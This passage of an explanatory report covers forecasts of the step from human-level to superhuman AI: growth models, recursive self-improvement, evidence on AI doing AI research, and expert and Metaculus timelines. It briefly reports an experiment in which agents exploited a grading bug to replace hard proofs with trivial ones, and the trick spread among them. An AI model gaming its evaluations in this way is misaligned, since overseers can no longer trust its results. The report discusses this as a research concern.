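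Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales proposes a simpler check, which is to look for trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He told Information Age he was confident that someone would find some. He is probably right, but the same test would count against people too, since most adults can't do some things that a calculator can. A few such failures would show that Astra doesn't match people at everything, but it could still match a median person on most cognitive tasks, which is the standard Genewein and colleagues use.

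Astra may already meet that standard, at least for work on a screen, but nobody has published a comparison broad enough to show whether it does. ARC Prize's requirement is harder to meet because it covers every skill a person can learn. Participants in ARC Prize's human tests tried about nine games in 90 minutes, so Astra has matched people at learning things that take them about ten minutes.

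## From human level to superhuman: growth models and measurements

Even if Astra or one of its successors counts as AGI, it would still have to outperform whole groups of experts to count as ASI. Estimates for that step range from months to many decades. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up the research faster than it gets harder.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

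In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for a short interval between human-level and superhuman AI. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one than people could, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

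Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and the gains then halve each time to 5 points, 2.5 and so on, every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection, arguing that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows the process.

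The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possibilities by speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow transition from human-level to superhuman AI takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He described the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement increases the effort available for the next one. Bostrom expected this to make the transition explosive. But if recalcitrance rises faster than the effort, progress slows however intelligent the system is.

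The record of narrow AI suggests a slow transition. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. Grace found few cases in which AI crossed the human range in years rather than decades, mostly in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. AlphaGo Zero later crossed that range in Go after three days of training, but researchers had been writing Go programs for decades.

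Grace also gives a reason why general AI might improve faster. Each doubling of hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger. She very roughly estimates, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. A gain of 1,000 points would then take 17 to 33 doublings for a chess program, but only three or four for something that scaled like a brain. She calls both correlations behind the estimate problematic. A more important difference may be that people did all the work of improving chess programs, so we can't infer from those four decades how fast a system would improve if it could help write its successor.

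### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

When something grows exponentially, it always takes the same time to double. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself increases as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. One equation covers both:

dx/dt = c · x^p.

With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p above 1, growth reaches a "singularity" in the mathematical sense, because x becomes infinite at a finite time, 1 / (c(p − 1)x₀^(p−1)), where x₀ is the starting value.

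Three growth paths can look the same in the first year and then diverge. Suppose the first doubling takes a year in each. If every later doubling also takes a year, ten doublings, or growth by a factor of about 1,000, take ten years. If each takes three quarters as long as the last, ten doublings take three years and nine months, and infinitely many take four years. If each takes a quarter longer than the last, ten doublings take 33 years.

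Nothing physical becomes infinite, so hyperbolic growth has to end. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before a singularity, but say that nobody knows when those frictions would take effect in AI research. It also matters which quantity is growing. If effective compute rises tenfold a year but each tenfold increase adds only a fixed amount of ability, then ability grows linearly.

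### A worked model of the interval

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences built a simple model that shows how much feedback could matter. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures research capability on a scale x, where 0 is today's AI and 1 is the limit of what the current approach can reach. He places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, purely for illustration. Without feedback, capability grows as

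dx/dt = r(1 − x)².

Here r sets the general pace, and the squared term makes progress harder near the limit. Research is a quarter as productive at AGI as it is today, and one twenty-fifth as productive at ASI. Starting from x = 0, the solution is x = rt / (1 + rt), so the time needed to reach a given x is

t = x / (r(1 − x)).

AGI therefore takes 1/r years and ASI takes 4/r years. If AGI takes ten years, ASI takes forty, arriving thirty years after AGI. Burtsev sets r at 1/24 per year so that AGI arrives in 2050, matching recent expert surveys. ASI then follows 72 years later.

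The ratio of four to one depends entirely on his assumptions. If he had set ASI at 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would take nine times as long as AGI. If productivity fell in proportion to 1 − x instead of its square, and AGI arrived after ten years, ASI would arrive about 23 years from the start.

He then adds feedback by multiplying the growth rate by a factor that rises with the AI's own capability. An improvement takes half a year to affect research, because developers first have to build it into a new system. The strength of the feedback depends on a, the recursive gain, and on χ, the share of that gain that survives testing and integration. Burtsev compares the two with σ, the rate at which research gets harder:

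R = χa / σ.

When R is above 1, a small improvement in AI helps the next round of research more than the extra difficulty hinders it, so improvements amplify each other. Similarly, an epidemic grows as long as its reproduction number is above 1, meaning each patient infects more than one other person. The table gives Burtsev's results in years from 2026.

| Scenario | Gain (a) | AGI | ASI | Interval |
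|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72 |
| R always below 1 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 |
| R briefly above 1 | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 |
| Stronger feedback | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong feedback | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 6, and ignoring the half-year delay, feedback makes research about 13 times as productive by the time of AGI and 80 times as productive by ASI. Increasing difficulty cancels most of this, so progress runs at three to four times today's pace from AGI to ASI. Without feedback, it would slow to a twenty-fifth of today's pace by ASI. R falls below 1 roughly halfway between AGI and ASI, but by then little progress is left to make before ASI.

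In the last scenario, the interval is shorter than the half-year delay, so the system passes ASI before any improvement made at AGI level can affect research. The acceleration therefore comes from systems that weren't yet AGI. A warning period that begins with AGI would be nearly useless in this case.

Burtsev also modelled several laboratories that learn from each other. In one scenario, each laboratory alone has R below 1, but they share improvements so readily that the group has R above 1, and the interval is 2.8 years. In another, with global competition, more research effort and less sharing, AGI arrives nine months earlier, but the interval is 4.5 years.

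A shortage of hardware could lengthen all of these intervals. Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much computation as AGI and that capacity grows by about 28% a year (0.25 on a natural logarithmic scale). If the world has twice the capacity that AGI needs when it reaches AGI, the remaining fiftyfold increase takes nearly 16 years. That would delay ASI by about four years in the scenario with a gain of 3. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase takes a little more than three years.

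Burtsev describes these times as consequences of his assumptions, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or how quickly AI research is getting harder. The model is still useful for showing that a modest difference in feedback can change the interval between AGI and ASI far more than the date of AGI. In the last row, AGI arrives about 20 years earlier than in the first, and ASI 91 years earlier.

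### Forecasts of a software explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) try to estimate the feedback from historical data. They define a software intelligence explosion as a runaway improvement in algorithms that doesn't need additional chips. They conclude that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

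The crucial parameter is q, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If automated research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/q − 1) times as long as the last, which is 89% as long at q = 1.2 and 135% as long at q = 0.7. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings would take about six months at q = 1.2 and almost four and a half years at q = 0.7. Historical data on algorithms aren't nearly good enough to tell these values apart with confidence.

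Even if q is high enough, the calculation could be wrong because training a system from scratch takes months and testing a new algorithm often requires expensive experiments. Eth and Davidson find possible workarounds for both problems, such as improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large such an explosion might be. Their main inputs were the initial speed-up from full automation (between 2 and 32 times), the returns to research (q, between 0.4 and 3.6) and the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 powers of ten). They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

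These are years of progress at recent rates, so they don't translate directly into an interval between AGI and ASI. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, it grows 1,000-fold in three years. Nobody knows whether this is enough to turn the equivalent of one competent person into something better than a whole research field. Running 1,000 times as many copies might be enough for some problems but not for others.

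The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made a more direct estimate in 2025. Its median was about one year from a superhuman coder to ASI. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task in AI research better and faster than the best engineers. The group guessed how long people would need for each step without AI help, then divided by how much AI speeds up research at that stage. For example, people alone might need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one far beyond them. If AI speeds up research 25-fold at the start of this step and 250-fold at the end, the step would take two or three months.

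Both inputs are guesses about a situation that has never occurred. This step alone would take about nine months if the speed-up stayed at 25, and nearly four years if it stayed at 5. The group's newer AI Futures model, from December 2025, simulates the whole feedback loop and gives a large role to "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. An AI with better taste learns more from the same chips, so improvements in taste could keep research accelerating even if the number of chips doesn't grow.

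In 2025, Steven Byrnes guessed that a new kind of AI would need 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from first looking impressive to far outperforming people at almost everything. By that estimate, a team of ten could do the work in three years at most, even without help from the AI. Byrnes contrasts his estimate with the millions of person-years that he thinks the *AI 2027* forecast implies.

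He bases this on the missing algorithm he described in 2021. People invented farming, mathematics and space travel with much the same brains, so he thinks a single learning algorithm must be enough for all three. An AI with that algorithm wouldn't need a separate research programme for each ability. Its developers could also enlarge its network, speed it up and make many copies of it, none of which evolution could easily do for people. His count starts when the new method first does something impressive, so it excludes the search for the method, which could take decades.

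Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft without a new brain, which suggests that the algorithm is powerful. But this took thousands of generations and a great many experiments. Byrnes's estimate covers the research needed to build the system, but the system would still have to learn whatever superhuman work requires. His scenario also doesn't apply if developers reach AGI by extending language models, because the interval would then begin with a different kind of system.

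### The case for a slower transition

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that belief in an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its supporters haven't justified. He thinks claims of sustained acceleration need strong evidence because such acceleration is unusual. He points out that good ideas tend to become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back an otherwise fast process, and that chips need energy and materials. He also notes that exponential improvements in hardware have often produced only roughly linear improvements in what computers can do.

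The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, according to figures that Genewein and colleagues cite. But they argue that an 18-fold increase is much easier to achieve with artificial researchers. Training more people takes years, while a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI system within hours by moving chips from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget could pay for that many copies after about 15 months.

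This helps only with the thinking part of research, as they acknowledge. Copies also don't make ideas easier to find. If every round of progress needs 18 times as many researchers as the last, a company would soon run out of chips.

Genewein and colleagues describe a more unusual obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a language model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model, lacking concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation, would work its way to general relativity. If AI systems mainly recombine human concepts, they might become fast and knowledgeable without getting far beyond human understanding. New concepts would then have to come from observing and testing the physical world, which would limit progress to the speed of experiments.

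Nobody has run this test at full scale, and the comparison is a little unfair because people before Newton also failed to discover relativity, and physicists took more than two centuries after him to do it. According to the same report, though, large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if each one stays near human level.

Automated research also needs a way to tell whether a new system is better, and people will find it harder to judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. AI systems under strong pressure to improve a score also look for mistakes in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents was supposed to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but they could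 not stop the others. A self-improving system that learned from such scores would get better at cheating rather than at mathematics.

The report treats all of these as open questions. It suggests that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly if companies can run hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers, and that training data may run short without stopping progress. It presents evaluation as a greater concern, and describes a crisis that slows AI development as a serious possibility. Governments might also slow development deliberately after an accident or a public backlash.

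Thorstad argues well against growth that accelerates forever, but the interval between human-level AI and ASI could be short without such growth. Burtsev's model has a fixed limit and research that gets steadily harder, and it still produces an interval of less than six months if the feedback is strong. Growth along an S-shaped curve reaches ASI slowly only if ASI lies near the top, and nobody knows where on the curve it lies.

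### How much AI research AI already does

Most direct evidence about the feedback comes from AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's engineers wrote all their code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes about 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

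All of these figures are self-reported. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one, and people tend to ask for more code when agents make it easy to write. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than the researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

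In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent, because a large rise in AI's share of the work can have a small effect on the overall pace. If 26% of the work took no time and everything else stayed the same, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. Doubling the pace this way would require half of the work to take no time. This isn't a strict limit, because AI can also do work that people would not otherwise have done, such as running many more variations of an experiment.

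OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

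OpenAI's researchers use these systems a lot. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures only spending, so it doesn't show how much of the agents' work was useful.

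Outside tests have been less favourable. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computation to improve on a record from March 2026, but their contributions were small.

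At the price people paid for improvements, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, so the agents needed only a small gain to match them. The agents also started late in the contest, after people had found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes this pattern by comparing an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. The robot saves a lot of work at first, then stops being useful until somebody builds a taller one.

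Optimising a program is an unusually well-defined kind of research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

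Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors knew the answers they had reached themselves, which may have made them stricter. Still, the result agrees with OpenAI's description of an intern that does assigned tasks while people decide what is worth doing. The systems seem to have automated much of the work of carrying out AI research, but rather less of the judgement. Astra came out after this test, and nobody has published a comparable test of it.

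### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and his colleagues turn these scattered figures into a test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. The answer depends on a loop with three links. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms lead to more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. To get the strength of the loop, they multiply

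return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, the acceleration fades.

For the first link, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when training computation increases 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The second link therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

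They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude improved by 16 points after February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% productivity gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four.

If a breakthrough tripled algorithmic efficiency, the index would rise by about seven points. If each point raised research effort by 15%, the more capable AI would triple research effort, which would eventually triple efficiency again, and the cycle would continue. At 9% per point, research effort would rise only 1.9-fold, then 1.4-fold in the next round, and the effect would gradually disappear.

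The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. People are also bad at judging these gains. In a 2025 experiment that the paper cites, AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced programmers. Making staff more productive also doesn't increase research effort by the same factor, because much of that effort consists of experiments that run on chips.

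However, an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and his colleagues expect the figure to be rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers much more than GPT-2 did.

The threshold is just as uncertain. In the sources they list, estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% or 8%, so the fourfold productivity gain would be enough. With 2.5-fold progress, one of the estimates for the largest models, the threshold would rise to about 18%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If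 research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

So the available figures don't show self-sustaining acceleration, but the calculation can't establish that there is none. Two of the co-authors wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun in the first sense, but the published evidence doesn't show that it has begun in either of the others.

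Even a loop stronger than 1 might produce only a spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total cost. Gains are also limited when a program is already close to its best possible speed. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

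Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but more slowly at tasks that need data from the outside world. A narrow acceleration wouldn't be enough for ASI, since a system could be far ahead of every mathematician and still need years to gain the experience to run a hospital better than its staff. But it could become a broad one if it led to a method for learning efficiently on the job, the ability Patel and Sutskever think is missing.

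## Surveys and forecasts of the dates

Most forecasters estimate when human-level or superhuman AI will exist without detailing how it would learn. These dates give the waiting time, but not the training time or the experience time. Forecasters also needn't expect the system to teach itself, because a model trained entirely on human text would count if it met the question's definition. These definitions differ a great deal, which is one reason recent median forecasts range from 2027 to 2098.

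### AI researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, mainly asking when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones such as repairing a roof, better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher standard than Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI, which compares AI with the median person.

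*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that nothing disrupts science. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 50% year had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. A child born in December 2026 would turn 16, the age at which people in the 11-country study reached adult levels of cognitive ability, in late 2042.

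All three revisions moved the date earlier. Researchers who expect to keep revising in one direction should move their forecasts now, so repeated shifts the same way suggest that the earlier rounds were too cautious. But three revisions are weak evidence, especially since different people answered each time.

For the latest round, AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, which left 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, since people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. The answers were also old by the time they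 appeared, since they date from December 2024, three months after OpenAI released o1 and before DeepSeek released R1-Zero.

The wording of the question can change the forecast by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do all occupations, the 50% year was 2098, 56 years later than for all tasks. In 2023, the gap was 69 years. The gap makes little sense because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people continuing to work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not be thinking carefully. The first explanation is doubtful, because AI Impacts told respondents in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage. Since a change of wording can move the answer by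 more than 50 years, the five-year move from 2047 to 2042 doesn't mean much.

The surveys also covered what happens after AI reaches human level. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Experts gave similar answers in 2012 and 2013 to the survey reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. These intervals are much longer than the one year in some growth models. The AI Impacts interval also starts well after the point where Genewein and colleagues would say AGI had arrived, because HLMI already outperforms human workers at every task.

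A smaller poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have held both views, presumably because they expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

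### Experts and superforecasters

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting geopolitical events) whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

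People who quote the 2050 date often leave out the condition that AGI comes at all. An 80% chance of AGI this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives a 40% chance by 2050. By the same rough arithmetic, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. The panel must also agree that the system is AGI, and the dispute over Astra suggests that this could take a while.

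Experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions made by the heads of AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar divide among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at AI companies.

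### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, has much earlier dates. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" AI.

The weakly general system must pass a typed Turing test, do well on a test of language reasoning and on the mathematics part of a college entrance exam, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The last condition limits the system's experience time, which other forecasts ignore.

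To count as general AI, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if the system could already do any office job. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, repeats these criteria.

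Both dates have quickly moved earlier. The date for general AI was April 2033 in a February 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and it moved 29 months earlier over the next eight months. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028 in June, and it had moved almost ten months earlier by October.

Metaculus forecasters also expect the first superintelligent AI, defined as one that matches or beats the best people at anything people could do in 2021, 28 months after the first weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. These dates are inconsistent, because a superintelligence by this definition could assemble a model car, as general AI must. This may be partly because only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The range shown beside the 28-month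 forecast is also very wide, from 8 to 117 months.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts, and has revised its dates both earlier and later. In April 2025, its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, meaning that they put more than half of the probability on the years after 2027.

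The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* gives 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

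One reason was that METR's time horizons had grown faster than he expected. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs at 80% success from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

They therefore began to extrapolate from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5. One doubling makes them twice as fast, and a second makes them three times as fast. This method doesn't require choosing a horizon, but programmers are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

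The biggest change followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of improvement.

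Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The second milestone is lower than ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because it compares AI with individual experts.

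METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues also use. They tried several simple extrapolations to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Continuing the recent trend in "research taste" gave July or September 2027, and continuing the growth in self-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

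They also looked at only those simulated futures from their own model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. However, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. A model this far off may have a flaw that selecting the right runs can't fix. The group says it doesn't yet know where the model went wrong.

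### Disagreement over the METR report

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence in the METR report, because Anthropic redacted it as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Karthik Tadepalli largely supported METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report bears only on how soon AI will automate AI research. People with longer timelines mostly doubt a later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in every other field. They think this step requires data from outside AI research that take time to collect, and the report has no evidence about it. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic's progress sped up partly because it had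 more computation for experiments, which would mean that AI itself contributed less.

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that test scores reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario implies. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than either implies. Naam's objection applies more to the long-term forecasts than to METR's findings at Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

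These objections don't rule out 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at just under 50%.

### Developers and sceptics

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. OpenAI has also set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target covers only one kind of work, and a company that is raising money has reasons to sound ambitious.

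Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 biological anchors forecast had a median of about 2050, now works at METR. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 she said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but asked for far more and better evidence.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a wider range of dates. In June 2026, he put the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he explains that faster AI research could bring the date forward, while difficulty with continual learning or a shortage of chips could delay it. He expects a further wait before such a system does even half of these jobs, and gives an even chance that the wait will be less than ten years.

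Yann LeCun rejects large language models as a path to human-level intelligence. In his view, trends in their test scores can't show when AGI will arrive because they measure progress on the wrong kind of system. Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years also depends on someone finding a better way for AI to learn.

The table shows how old a child born in December 2026 would be on each of these dates. Where a forecast gives only a year, the age is for the end of that year.

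| Forecast | Made in | What has to exist | Median date | Child's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | 2027 | 1 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2026 | One system that passes four tests | September 2027 | About 9 months |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembly | November 2030 | Almost 4 |
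| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 8 |
| AI Impacts survey, all tasks | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
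| AI Impacts survey, all occupations | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 | 72 |

By the experts' date, the child could have finished university. By the Metaculus date for general AI, she wouldn't have started school.

### How good the forecasters have been

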